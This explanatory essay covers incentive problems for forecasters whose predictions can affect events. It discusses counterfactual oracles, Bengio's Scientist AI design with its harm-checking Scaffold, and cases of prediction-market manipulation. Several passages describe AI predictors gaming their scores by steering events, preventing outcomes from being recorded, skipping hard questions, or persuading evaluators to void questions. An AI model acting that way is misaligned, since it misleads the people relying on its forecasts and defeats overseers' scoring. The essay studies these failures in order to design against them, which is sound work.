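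The corrected loss that Boeken and colleagues propose leaves out the event's own uncertainty, which reduces the incentive to keep the outcome from being recorded. With a default payoff of 0 for a void question, an honest predictor that knows the event's chance expects neither to gain nor to lose if the question is voided, whatever the chance is. A less informed predictor still gains a little. If it thinks the chance is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, and reports 60%, its expected loss when the outcome is recorded is 0.04, compared with 0.24 under the ordinary Brier loss.

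### Two scores for the counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle has a default payoff of 0 and earns a score only if a random draw hides its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the scoring rules −(F − o)² and 2Fo − o² as interchangeable for this oracle, where F is the outcome and o is the answer. The rules differ only by F², which the oracle can't influence when its answer is hidden, so an honest answer is best under both.

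But the two rules create opposite incentives to influence the draw. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, an honest answer earns −p(1 − p) on average under the first rule and p² under the second. When p = 0.5, these averages are −0.25 and 0.25. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore avoid being scored under the first rule and try to be scored under the second.

The difference can be much larger when F isn't limited to 0 and 1. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with 26 fictional companies, the most profitable one earns exactly 25 if nobody reads the forecast. A correct forecast scores 0 under the first rule, so the oracle has nothing to gain or lose from the draw. The same forecast scores 625 under the second rule.

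The rules also differ if the predictor can influence the event. When the forecast for the fundraising drive is public, reports of 0 and 1 both have an expected score of −0.10 under the first rule. Under the second rule, reporting 1 scores 0.80 and reporting 0 scores 0, so the predictor has a reason to prefer success.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper on indifference shows when the default payoff doesn't matter. They call an event "unriggable" if nothing the agent does can change its probability. An agent that receives a constant payoff when an unriggable event happens behaves as if that event were impossible, whatever the constant is. So if the draw is unriggable, under either rule the oracle answers as if its answer were certain to stay hidden.

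They illustrate the opposite case with a robot that works first at the door of a concert hall and then at the bar. At the door it gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and at the bar it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Staff check the ages of only 1% of people. The robot averages about 0.5 points per person if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. A predictor that can influence which of its forecasts are scored has a similar opportunity.

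### How a question loses its outcome

A predictor that helps to write its own questions can make them too vague to settle. "Will the drive go well?" is much easier to leave unresolved than "Will the drive raise $100,000 by 1 June?" A predictor might also influence whoever judges the result. Della Penna points out that using separate calls to a language model for advice and evaluation doesn't make the two independent if the evaluator reads the adviser's report, or if the report can change the marking rules. For example, a predictor might persuade the evaluator to void a question by emphasizing its ambiguities in the forecast.

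A forecast can also lead people to cancel the test that would have checked it. A company told that its new drug has a 5% chance of passing a trial may never run the trial. Counting a cancelled trial as a failure gives every question an outcome, but a predictor that can cause a cancellation still has an incentive to do so, because it gets a perfect score by reporting a 0% chance.

Delay can have the same effect as cancellation. The rules of *Contest* require an oracle to receive its reward by the end of an episode, so somebody has to estimate any outcome that isn't known by then. The oracle may therefore gain by delaying the outcome past the deadline, if it expects a higher reward from the estimate than from the actual outcome.

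Sometimes the event itself destroys the record. In online discussion of the counterfactual oracle, someone proposed having it predict crimes so that people could prevent them. But if an attack destroyed the scoring machine, the oracle would never receive a reward for predicting it. One suggested remedy was to score the forecast immediately as if the attack had succeeded, then correct the score later if the machine survived.

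That would work for an oracle that directly maximises the reward its designers define. An oracle trained on experience learns only from cases in which the training system survived, so it would still learn not to predict successful attacks. But it could learn to predict failed attacks, and those forecasts would at least serve as warnings.

### Outcomes that depend on a decision

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it makes the loan. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if it releases them, and a doctor sees how well a treatment works only in patients who receive it. If the decision follows the forecast, the forecast determines which outcomes people observe. Della Penna notes that ordinary proper scoring fails here for this reason. In the earlier example of two treatments, the doctor always saw one result and could score the forecast for it, but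 a bank that refuses a loan has no result to score the forecast against.

Suppose the bank lends only if a model puts the risk of default below 20%, and the model gets a payoff of 0 for each refused applicant. If an applicant has a 15% risk, an honest report leads to a loan, and the model's expected loss is about 0.13. Reporting 25% leads to a refusal and no loss. The model therefore gains by turning away everyone whose repayment isn't certain, and its record on the few remaining loans looks excellent.

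Giving the model a score of −0.25 for each refusal creates the opposite problem. If an applicant has a 30% risk, an honest report leads to a refusal and a score of −0.25. Reporting 19% gets the applicant a loan and gives the model an expected score of −0.22, so the model gains by understating the risk.

For this bank, a payoff of −0.16 removes both incentives to misreport. It equals the expected score for an honestly reported risk of 20%, the bank's cut-off. If an applicant's risk is below the cut-off, the model's expected score from an honest report is better than −0.16. If the risk is above the cut-off, the expected score from a loan is worse than −0.16, even if the model reports just under 20% to get the loan approved. The model's expected score still depends on whether the loan is made, but a loan improves it exactly when the bank wants to lend. The method works for any fixed cut-off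 below 50%, as long as the bank follows it consistently.

The model still has no incentive to be accurate about refused applicants, since it receives the same reward whether it reports a risk of 40% or 90%. The bank could solve this with the reweighting described earlier for the two treatments. It would lend to a random one in twenty of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and count each of their scores twenty times. The bank would need to know the probability of each decision or have an unbiased estimate of the weights, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether such an estimate exists.

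Refunds in betting markets work differently because their effect depends on the price the trader paid. Suppose a trader pays 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the drive succeeds. If the chance of success is 60%, the trader's expected profit is zero, so annulling the market and refunding the stake would make no difference on average. If bad news then cuts the chance to 20%, the contract is worth only 20 cents, so a refund would gain the trader 40 cents at the seller's expense.

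### Choosing easy questions

A predictor can also avoid a hard question by declining to answer it, and the same algebra applies. If a skipped question scores 0, the predictor never gains by answering, because an honest forecast has an expected score of 0 at best. If a skipped question scores −0.16, the predictor answers only when it puts the chance of the event below 20% or above 80%.

Skipping a question is usually less harmful than preventing it from resolving. People who don't get a forecast know to look elsewhere, and the event goes ahead as it would have anyway. A predictor that voids a question may already have given people a bad forecast to act on, or caused them to cancel something worthwhile. Operators can discourage skipping by choosing the questions themselves and penalizing each refusal by 0.25 or more, but this doesn't stop a predictor from answering and then preventing the question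 from resolving.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats missing forecasts and missing outcomes differently. The system uses the negative Brier loss to train language models on questions about real events, most due to resolve the next day. A model that fails to give a valid probability gets −1, so it can't gain by refusing to answer. If the system can't find an outcome at the scheduled time, it drops the question from training. Over five days, this happened to an average of 35.65% of questions. Outcomes can be missing because the source websites post them late or because events are postponed or cancelled.

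The models have little opportunity to keep an outcome from being recorded. They search the web before answering, while separate software writes the questions and looks up the results. In the simplest reward-based training update, dropping a question has the same effect as giving it a score of 0. FutureWorld instead compares four attempts at the same question and drops all four if the outcome is missing, so an attempt that prevented the outcome from appearing would gain no advantage over the other three.

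Missing outcomes can still distort a model's forecasts even when the model has no influence on them. Suppose half of all fundraising drives succeed, and organisers announce every success by the next day but only 60% of failures. Successes make up 62.5% of the recorded outcomes, so a model trained on those records learns to report 62.5% instead of 50%.

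## Can training be arranged so that the consequences of a forecast never count?

A predictor gains from a missing or steered outcome only if someone scores it on events that its answers could have affected. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose never scoring a predictor on such events. Their "Scientist AI" would learn from a fixed set of records, and nothing that happened because of its answers would count in its training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a formal argument.

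*The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, compares the problem to predicting the World Cup while playing for Brazil. A player could forecast a Brazilian defeat and then lose on purpose. The system's forecasts can still affect events, because people will read its answers and act on them, but the design tries to ensure that training never rewards the system for changing events to make its forecasts come true.

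### Learning from fixed records

The central component, the Predictor, receives a statement and some background facts and returns the probability that the statement is true. Developers train it to approximate a Bayesian posterior. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every theory of how the world works before any data come in, with higher probabilities for shorter theories. Each theory then gains or loses probability according to how well it explains the data.

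Suppose there are two theories with equal prior probability. Under the first, donors respond to forecasts as in the fundraising drive, so a forecast of p gives a 0.1 + 0.8p chance of success. Under the second, donors ignore forecasts and every drive has an even chance. The records contain ten drives with a published forecast of 0.8, and seven of them succeeded. That result is about 2.2 times as probable under the first theory as under the second, so the first theory's posterior probability is 69%. The calculation does not depend on what would happen if people came to believe either theory.

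Most text enters the dataset as a record that someone said something. A newspaper's claim that a bank is sound becomes a record that the newspaper said so on a certain date, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the bank is sound. Bengio and colleagues intend this step to keep the Predictor from imitating human writers, who often write to achieve some goal. It also helps with the problem of forecasts influencing events, because an old forecast stays in the records as a possible cause of what followed.

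The posterior gives one answer to each question, and the training loss is zero only when the Predictor matches it on every question. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues called this uniqueness critical, because a system with several equally good answers could choose among them based on their effects. They noted an exception for questions that assume something the records make impossible. Probability theory doesn't fix an answer to these, so any reply satisfies the objective.

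### Treating an answer as an action

When a forecaster publishes 0.8, readers may infer that the forecaster knows the drive is strong. The Predictor must not draw that inference from its own answer, so it treats a published answer as an intervention, written do(report = q), as though someone had set the number from outside. An intervention can change later events but is not evidence about earlier ones.

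In the election where a confident forecast keeps supporters at home, the Predictor would be asked separately for the candidate's chance under each forecast the system might publish. That chance is 90% if the system publishes nothing, 64% if it publishes 90%, 84% if it publishes 70%, and 78% if it publishes 78%. Ordinary code outside the Predictor, called the Scaffold, then looks for a number that will still be right after publication, and releases 78%. A written rule therefore determines which number to publish, a choice that a model's scores on old elections leave open. The Scaffold would release 70% only if the Predictor wrongly claimed that publishing 70% leads to a 70% chance.

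During training, the Predictor may simulate sequences in which the system publishes an answer, people react and an event follows, but no learning signal may pass back through the published answer. Developers need the same stop-gradient when they train a predictor against simulated donors.

Answers to the hypothetical questions may be hard to get right, because the records show how people responded to published forecasts, and at first none of those came from this system. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset. *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes evaluating such questions accurately as an open problem.

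### What has to stay out of training

The design's main rule is that no signal in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. The rule covers the training objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoint (which saved version of the model to keep). It applies whether those consequences have happened or are only predicted or wanted.

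Rewarding the Predictor whenever a drive succeeds would obviously break this rule. So would using the live Brier score of published forecasts as a reward, or keeping whichever checkpoint best forecast last month's public drives. Even a safety team would break it by penalising Predictors for causing disasters. The design uses a separate check to avoid harm when the system releases an answer.

The Predictor can still learn about consequences. Bengio and colleagues sketch a loss with two parts. The first fits the Predictor's explanations to the records, and the second makes its predictions about the future follow from those explanations, with a stop-gradient between the two. Without the stop-gradient, if future drives were hard to forecast, the Predictor could lower its loss by changing its explanation of how past donors behaved.

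Ordinary training of a forecaster on questions resolved long ago already follows most of this rule, as long as the developers also use old questions to choose checkpoints. The Scientist AI adds explicit questions about the system's own influence, and it moves the choice of which answer to publish out of the model and into code that people can read.

### Shuffling the future

Developers can search their code for forbidden signals, but a signal might enter indirectly, so the designers wanted a mathematical definition of training that ignores consequences. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues required that neither the Predictor nor any update to it depend on what preferences someone might have about the effects of its answers. The July paper replaced this requirement with a symmetry.

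A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every swap of possible futures that preserves the past and the prior. For a fair coin that will be tossed tomorrow, one such swap exchanges each future with the one in which heads and tails, and everything that depends on them, have changed places. It leaves the past alone, and it preserves the prior because each future is as likely as its partner. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give heads and tails the same probability, 50%.

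In symbols, let σ be any reversible reshuffling of possible worlds that preserves their prior probabilities and leaves the past unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every statement y with background x. A training objective is invariant if it gives Q and its shuffled version σQ the same loss. The updates are invariant if a step from one predictor to another is exactly as likely as the same step between their shuffled versions. The exact posterior passes the first test, and the proof is short. A shuffle changes neither the prior nor the records, so it can't change the probabilities that follow from them.

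The definition matters more when forecasts affect events. In an example from the paper, a token moves one step left or right each round. The published probability of a step to the right becomes the true probability, as long as it lies between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is honest, so a predictor could steer the token right or left without making an error.

Invariance restricts this because mirror-image positions must get mirror-image forecasts. The forecast at position zero therefore has to be 50%, and any pull towards +3 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −3 on the other. An invariant predictor can't drive the token to +3 from every starting position, but it can still drive it to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

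### Where the symmetry gives no protection

A swap needs two futures with the same probability. If a bank has a 10% chance of failing, no allowed shuffle exchanges failure with survival, so the definition doesn't compare them. Finer shuffles become possible if one pictures the bank's future as a draw from ten equally likely lots, one of which brings failure. An invariant predictor must treat all ten lots alike, but this constrains its answers about the bank only if people can ask about individual lots. The constraint therefore depends on what the system's questions can express, which Bengio and colleagues call a critical caveat but don't analyse.

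There is a worse gap for predictors that gain from certainty. The fundraising drive happens to be symmetric. Since f(1 − p) = 1 − f(p), the donors' response stays the same if success is swapped with failure and a report of p with a report of 1 − p. A predictor that reports 1 isn't invariant, because its shuffled version reports 0. But the designers require only the training to be invariant, since a network with random starting values would almost certainly not be.

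Suppose a developer ignores the main rule and rewards the predictor for its live score on published forecasts. A report of p has the same expected loss as a report of 1 − p, and for reports of 1 and 0 that loss is 0.10. Updates are as likely to lower a report from 0.4 to 0 as to raise one from 0.6 to 1. The objective and the updates both pass the formal test for swapping p with 1 − p, but they still train the predictor to steer events.

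The symmetry can reveal a reward for success over failure, but here it doesn't reveal a reward for making the result certain either way. The swap leaves certainty unchanged, just as it leaves position zero unchanged in the token example. The paper argues that an objective which favours one of two equally likely outcomes must fail the test. It leaves the exact relation between the definition and the plainly worded rule to future work. Preventing the kind of steering that accuracy rewards depends mostly on the plainly worded rule.

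### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training that never rewards steering could still produce a harmful predictor by accident. To bound the probability of this, the designers first name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of H compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the increase is too large. For example, if H is a bank failure and an alarming forecast would raise its probability from 10% to 50%, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a ninefold increase.

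A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of H by more than a set limit despite this check. Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's starting values are random. Let C be an upper limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

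probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Within any band, training can raise the dangerous fraction to at most C × R. The average over the bands can't exceed the largest value, so the overall probability is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

| Part of the argument | Status |
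|---|---|
| Shuffling the future leaves the exact posterior unchanged | Proved |
| The probability is at most C × R, if a finite C exists | Proved |
| A finite C exists | Assumed |
| C and R are small enough for the bound to be useful | Argued informally |
| Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| Answers from the exact posterior, released through the harm check, are safe enough | Assumed |

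The last assumption is strong because the check covers only one answer at a time. If a thousand releases each raised the odds of H by 1% and their effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold. The check also treats silence as the cautious choice, which it isn't for a sepsis alarm. And the posterior determines which Predictors count as dangerous, so the bound doesn't account for hazards that the records don't reveal.

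### The case for rarity

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. Their example is a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000.

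But a network's errors are rarely independent. One error about what slow manipulation looks like could make it misjudge all 10,000 replies, and the fraction would then be much closer to 1%. The paper says that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. According to its appendix, the rarity argument also weakens if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary widely with little change in its loss.

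The argument for a small C is that training has no signal that selects for the dangerous Predictors. Training could favour them only if they happened to share some feature it does respond to, such as the size of their gradients. This argument makes a large C seem less likely, without giving a numerical estimate.

Nobody can compute C or R directly for a realistic network. Testers can search a loss band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it. The July paper reports no trained system or experiments, and it sets requirements for converting text into records but doesn't supply a finished method. The design also calls for random starting values. Developers who started from an existing language model instead would need a new argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

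There is little reason to expect everyday steering to be rare among untrained networks. A habit of pushing every forecast away from 50% needs only one shared setting, so it may be common. The training target protects better against this habit, because overconfidence about old drives raises the loss and training on a fixed dataset corrects it.

### Goals that nobody rewarded

The designers also answer the objection that a hidden agent might form inside the Predictor anyway. In one version, which they credit to Paul Christiano, the posterior itself favours a theory with a hidden agenda. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues replied that such a theory would need extra instructions, and that ten extra bits would cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. They added that planning would use up computing power the theory needs for its other predictions. They still thought the threat needed more research.

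The 2026 reply distinguishes the posterior from the network that approximates it. The posterior can assign probability to the theory that a malicious agent is at work without being such an agent. If the evidence supported that theory, the posterior would predict more harm, and the Scaffold would withhold more answers. A network with a goal of its own would have to depart from the posterior on many safety questions at once, so the argument returns to C and R.

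Bengio and colleagues also want the system to explain its probabilities in ordinary language, so that people can check its reasoning. They accept that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

### Choosing among several honest answers

Even with a unique posterior, the Scaffold can have several valid forecasts to choose from. In the bank-run example, the Predictor can correctly predict that publishing 10%, 60% or 90% would make that number true. The Scaffold must pick one, using explicit criteria that people have audited.

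Reasonable criteria can select different answers. If the Scaffold chooses the answer with the least predicted harm, it publishes 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences and picks the answer that is least committal about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the Scaffold publishes 60%, and a run becomes six times as likely as under the first rule.

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate once it is published. In Hudson's intensive care example, a report of 70% or less leads to a 90% risk of death, and a higher report leads to a 20% risk. For such cases, the 2026 paper lets the Scaffold publish the number closest to the risk that results. Here that number is 70%, which is off by 20 percentage points, while any higher report is off by more than 50. A report of 70% also scores best, and it leaves these patients without extra care. A seemingly harmless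 rule in the Scaffold can therefore reproduce the steering that the training rule was meant to prevent.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to leaving any such choice open, because a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule makes the choice. The Scaffold's rules are outside the Predictor, but a rule based on predicted harm still takes its inputs from the Predictor. Heitzig also criticises the 2025 plan for suggesting that we ask what would happen if the answer had no effect, since anyone who reads the answer knows that this premise is false. The 2026 design largely avoids that criticism by asking what would happen after each possible answer.

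Heitzig's alternative is to publish a set of probabilities. Whichever part of the set readers act on, the resulting chance of the event must fall within the set. The set must also include the event's chance when the system gives no answer, and every probability in it must be one that some reading of the set would bring about. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, so the system has no choice about which set to publish.

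If people's reactions meet certain conditions and the answer must be an unbroken range, one end of the range is the chance of the event with no forecast. The other end is the honest forecast that someone would reach by publishing that chance, seeing how it changed, publishing the new one, and so on. Suppose a bank run has a 30% chance with no forecast, depositors' reactions meet the conditions, and this process leads to 10%. The system would then publish "10% to 30%".

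That answer omits the honest forecasts of 60% and 90%. Heitzig offers a second rule that includes every honest forecast, which in this case would give a range of at least 10% to 90%. Depositors would learn very little from such a wide range. Heitzig calls the decision between the two rules a real modelling choice, so the discretion passes to the designers, who at least use it in advance and in public. Heitzig also leaves open how to estimate people's reactions to sets that nobody has ever published.

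### Later datasets and outside buyers

The rule applies to one training run at a time. If people act on the first version's forecasts, the developers may include the outcomes in the second version's dataset. Bengio and colleagues allow this because the second version only has to explain those outcomes, and the first gained nothing by causing them.

The new records can still be misleading, as when low forecasts on even-numbered days and high ones on odd-numbered days made bank runs follow the date. Because the records include the forecasts, the second version can include the hypothesis that forecasts caused the runs. But if the pattern had no exceptions, the data can't establish whether the forecasts or the dates caused the runs, so the posterior probability is split between the two explanations. The records would also contain no evidence of what a high forecast does on an even-numbered day.

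Selection between versions is harder to control. The 2026 paper excludes any process that uses the results of deployment to choose future Predictors. A laboratory can follow that rule in its own work, but it can't stop customers from choosing suppliers by how accurate their deployed forecasts have been. Those choices favour predictors that steer events towards their forecasts, even if every supplier trained its model on fixed data.

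If dangerous Predictors are rare, a single round of selecting Predictors by their live record does limited damage. Suppose each training run has at most a one in a billion chance of producing a dangerous Predictor. The chance that a batch of 100 separately trained Predictors contains a dangerous one is then at most one in ten million, however the customer chooses among them. But if developers use the winner as the starting point for the next generation, this bound no longer applies, because it depends on random starting values. The bound also doesn't cover ordinary overconfidence, and selection by live record can quickly pick out overconfident Predictors.

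## What do prediction and betting markets show about people who can change the outcome?

Forecasters have some reason to influence events when customers renew contracts with whoever is most accurate. Traders on prediction markets have a much stronger reason, because every correct bet pays cash. They buy and sell contracts on events such as elections, product launches and share prices, and some of them can affect the events they bet on.

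### The manipulator's sum

A "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read its price as a rough probability. Someone who expects a fundraising drive to fail can buy a "no" contract, which pays $1 if the drive fails.

A trader who holds n "yes" contracts and raises the event's probability by d gains n × d dollars on average. Changing the event therefore pays if

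n × d > cost of changing it + (chance of being caught × penalty).

Suppose a trader buys 10,000 contracts at 50 cents each, then raises the drive's chance of success from 50% to 90% with well-timed donations. The contracts are worth $4,000 more, so the scheme is worthwhile if that gain outweighs the donations and the risk of punishment. With 100 contracts, the same change would add only $40.

A trader can raise their stake in an event by buying as many contracts as other people will sell, although heavy buying drives up the price. A predictor scored on its Brier loss can't raise its stake, and the most it can gain by steering one event is 0.25, the expected loss of an honest forecast at even odds.

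Traders also gain most from outcomes that seem unlikely. If a drive has a 5% chance of success, $5,000 buys 100,000 "yes" contracts, which pay $100,000 if the trader can make it succeed. If the trader instead spends the $5,000 on "no" contracts and makes sure the drive fails, the profit is only about $263. A predictor scored on accuracy would do best to secure whichever outcome is easier to bring about, usually the one that was already likely.

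### Optimists and pessimists inside a company

Some companies run prediction markets where staff bet on questions such as whether a project will meet its deadline. The staff know a lot about the project, but they can also help or hinder it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, gave what they believed was the first formal analysis of this problem.

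In their model, traders dislike risk and start with different opinions about the project. Each trader receives some private information, places a bet, and chooses how hard to push the project towards success or failure. A push multiplies the odds of success by some factor, and each further bit of pushing costs more than the last. The traders choose their pushes so that

cost of pushing slightly harder = (π − p) / A,

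where π is the trader's own probability of success, p is the price, and A measures the trader's dislike of risk. If the right-hand side is negative, the trader pushes towards failure. Anyone who bets on success therefore works for success, and anyone who bets against it works for failure.

Suppose that, after taking everything into account, an optimist puts the chance of success at 40% and an equally cautious pessimist puts it at 10%. In the model, the price is then about 21 cents. The optimist's estimate is 19 points from the price and the pessimist's is 11, so the optimist pushes harder. If the cost of a push rises with the square of its size, about three-quarters of their combined effort cancels out. That wasted effort uses up staff time and damages work, and the company gets nothing for it.

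The rest of the effort does change the project's chances. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that two equally cautious traders, on net, push the project towards success when the price is below 50 cents and towards failure when it is above. Their net effort never moves the price past 50 cents. These traders therefore make the event harder to predict, whereas the predictor in the fundraising drive gains by making the event easier to predict.

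The model assumes that helping the project is as hard as harming it by the same amount. In most offices, missing a deadline is much easier than meeting one, so traders in a real market might be more inclined to harm the project than to help it. Ottaviani and Sørensen offer no remedy and leave measuring the problem in real companies to later work.

### When the traders decide the outcome

Some markets have an automatic market-maker that pays traders using a scoring rule. Each trader moves the price and later receives the score of the new price minus the score of the old one. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies such a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, who also decide the outcome. After trading, each votes 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of their votes.

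The price starts at 0.5, and Alice trades first. Suppose she raises it to 0.75 and plans to vote 1. Under the quadratic score, Bob can raise the price to 1 and also vote 1, which earns him (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. He earns the same amount if he votes 0, which makes the contract worth 0.5, and moves the price back to 0.5. If Alice had stopped below 0.75, he would have earned more by voting 1, and if she had gone above it, by voting 0.

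So 0.75 is the highest price at which Bob will still cooperate. Alice then earns 0.1875. If she had raised the price to 1, Bob would have voted against her and she would have lost 0.25.

Alice and Bob each have private information about the question, and an honest vote would reveal it. When they cooperate, Bob's vote depends only on the price Alice set, and Alice's vote depends only on which way she traded. The final price still matches the outcome exactly. An auditor who compared the two would conclude that the market forecasts perfectly, even though the traders caused the outcome they had bet on.

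Alice can't be sure that Bob will trade, and if he doesn't, he votes honestly. But even a small chance that he will trade is enough to distort the price. If Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's information favours a vote of 1, she sets the price at 0.75 unless his chance of trading is below about 5%. Her price becomes an honest estimate of the result only below that level. Chakraborty and Das chose this two-person market as a worst case, and they exclude events like large elections, where one person has very little effect.

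### The price of removing the temptation

A company could pay forecasters in a way that never rewards sabotage. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) call such a payment rule "principal-aligned" in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. The principal is whoever runs the market and pays for the forecasts.

It is fairly easy to pay a single forecaster in a way that doesn't reward sabotage. Suppose the company wants a project to succeed and pays the forecaster 2Fo − o², where o is the forecast and F is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is one of the scores considered for the counterfactual oracle. An honest forecaster's average pay rises with the project's chance of success, so sabotage always lowers it. The rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, however, because in the fundraising drive a public report of 1 still earns the most.

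Removing the incentive for sabotage costs the company much more when there are many forecasters. A market based on a scoring rule is cheap because each trader is paid their own score minus the previous trader's, so the total payout depends only on the first and last prices. But this subtraction can also make sabotage profitable. A trader who finds the price at 0.9 can sabotage the project, set the price to 0 and earn 0.81. If the company stops subtracting the previous trader's score, sabotage is no longer profitable, but the company has to pay every trader a full score.

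A principal-aligned mechanism gives forecasters no incentive to act against the principal's interests. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of any such mechanism, relative to one without this protection, grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. They find a similar result when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

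### Four ways to profit from a bet

News reports often use "manipulation" for several kinds of conduct that have different effects on a forecast.

| What the trader does | Example | Effect on the event | Effect on the price as a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the event | An executive bets that a word will come up in a speech, then says it | Changes it | Can become accurate, because the trader makes it so |
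| Changes the measurement | A trader heats the thermometer that settles a weather bet | None | Can match the record but not the weather |
| Uses inside knowledge | An employee who has seen the sales figures bets on them | None | Usually becomes more accurate |
| Moves the price | A rich supporter buys contracts to make a candidate look popular | None, unless people react to the price | Becomes less accurate |

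Only the first two resemble a predictor that steers events or tampers with its score. The third is only learning, though it may be illegal. The fourth affects an event only through people who see the price, as a published forecast does.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

The best-documented recent case falls between changing an event and changing a measurement. In February 2026 the prediction market Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) presents evidence that some traders bought the contract and then traded Bitcoin in the last few seconds of the period to make their side win.

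In a typical period, people traded about 105,000 of these $1 contracts, while about $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contracts launched, the net flow of orders on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The increase was nearly four times as large when the bet was close to even and a small price change could decide it. The price partly reversed within ten seconds after the close, which suggests that the orders were not based on new information about Bitcoin's value.

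Dai and colleagues then took the 10% of periods (about 1,600) with the largest late orders relative to each period's usual trading and compared them with normal periods.

| | Normal periods | Periods with the largest late orders |
|---|---|---|
| Underdog wins a nearly even bet | 41% | 65%, when the orders backed it |
| Side with a 90–100% chance loses | 1% | 34%, when the orders opposed it |
| Total profit of 821 suspected wallets | About zero | $8.2 million |
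| Total profit of market-makers | $3.1 million | −$0.6 million |

The second row shows why traders can profit from causing unexpected outcomes. A contract on the losing side of an almost settled bet costs at most 10 cents, so $5,000 buys at least 50,000 of them. If pushing the Bitcoin price raises their chance of paying out from 1% to 34%, the trader gains at least $16,500 on average, minus any loss on the Bitcoin. Most of the money came from ordinary traders, who lost $7.6 million in the suspect periods.

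None of this proves what any particular trader intended. Dai and colleagues identified the 821 wallets by their profits, so those wallets would be profitable in any case. A large late order can change the result whatever the reason for it. The stronger evidence is that the orders began when the contract did and clustered where they mattered most. Market-makers protecting themselves against losses would have traded gradually and would have had almost nothing to protect when a bet was nearly decided.

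A simple change to the settlement rule largely stopped the late orders on Binance. After Bloomberg reported the findings, Polymarket announced that it would settle the contract on an average price, and by mid-August it was using the average over the last 60 seconds. Under that rule, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. A group of 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in suspect periods over the 79 days before the change made $8,000 over the next 79. Wallets chosen for past profits would probably have earned less anyway, but the drop in late orders on Binance doesn't depend on how the wallets were chosen. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which had the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one, had shown only a 7% rise in late orders and no detectable effect on the price.

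The traders in this case did raise or lower Bitcoin's price for a few seconds, and the contract was about that price, so nobody falsified it. But a price that a bettor has briefly moved doesn't help someone who wants to know where Bitcoin is heading.

### Whoever decides what happened

Every contract needs someone or something to declare the outcome. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2018) describes a market with no central operator, in which anyone can create a contract and name the source that settles it. In one example, the contract depends on the day's high temperature at San Francisco airport as given on the website Weather Underground, and the people who report the result copy the number from that page. A trader could therefore win by warming the thermometer or altering the page, without changing the weather.

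Augur protects the reporting step by making false reports expensive. Reporters stake tokens on the outcome they declare, and anyone who disagrees can stake more on a different one. If the first report has 100 tokens behind it, challengers need 200 to overturn it, and its defenders then need 300 to restore it. The next two reversals take 600 and 1,200. If a dispute grows large enough, the token splits into a separate version for each outcome, and every holder has to choose one. Peterson and colleagues expect the versions for false outcomes to become worthless, because nobody would trade on a market that settles bets wrongly.

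This defence makes manipulation more expensive, but it doesn't limit how much a manipulator can gain. A token holder who has bet enough money on a false outcome could still profit after losing the tokens.

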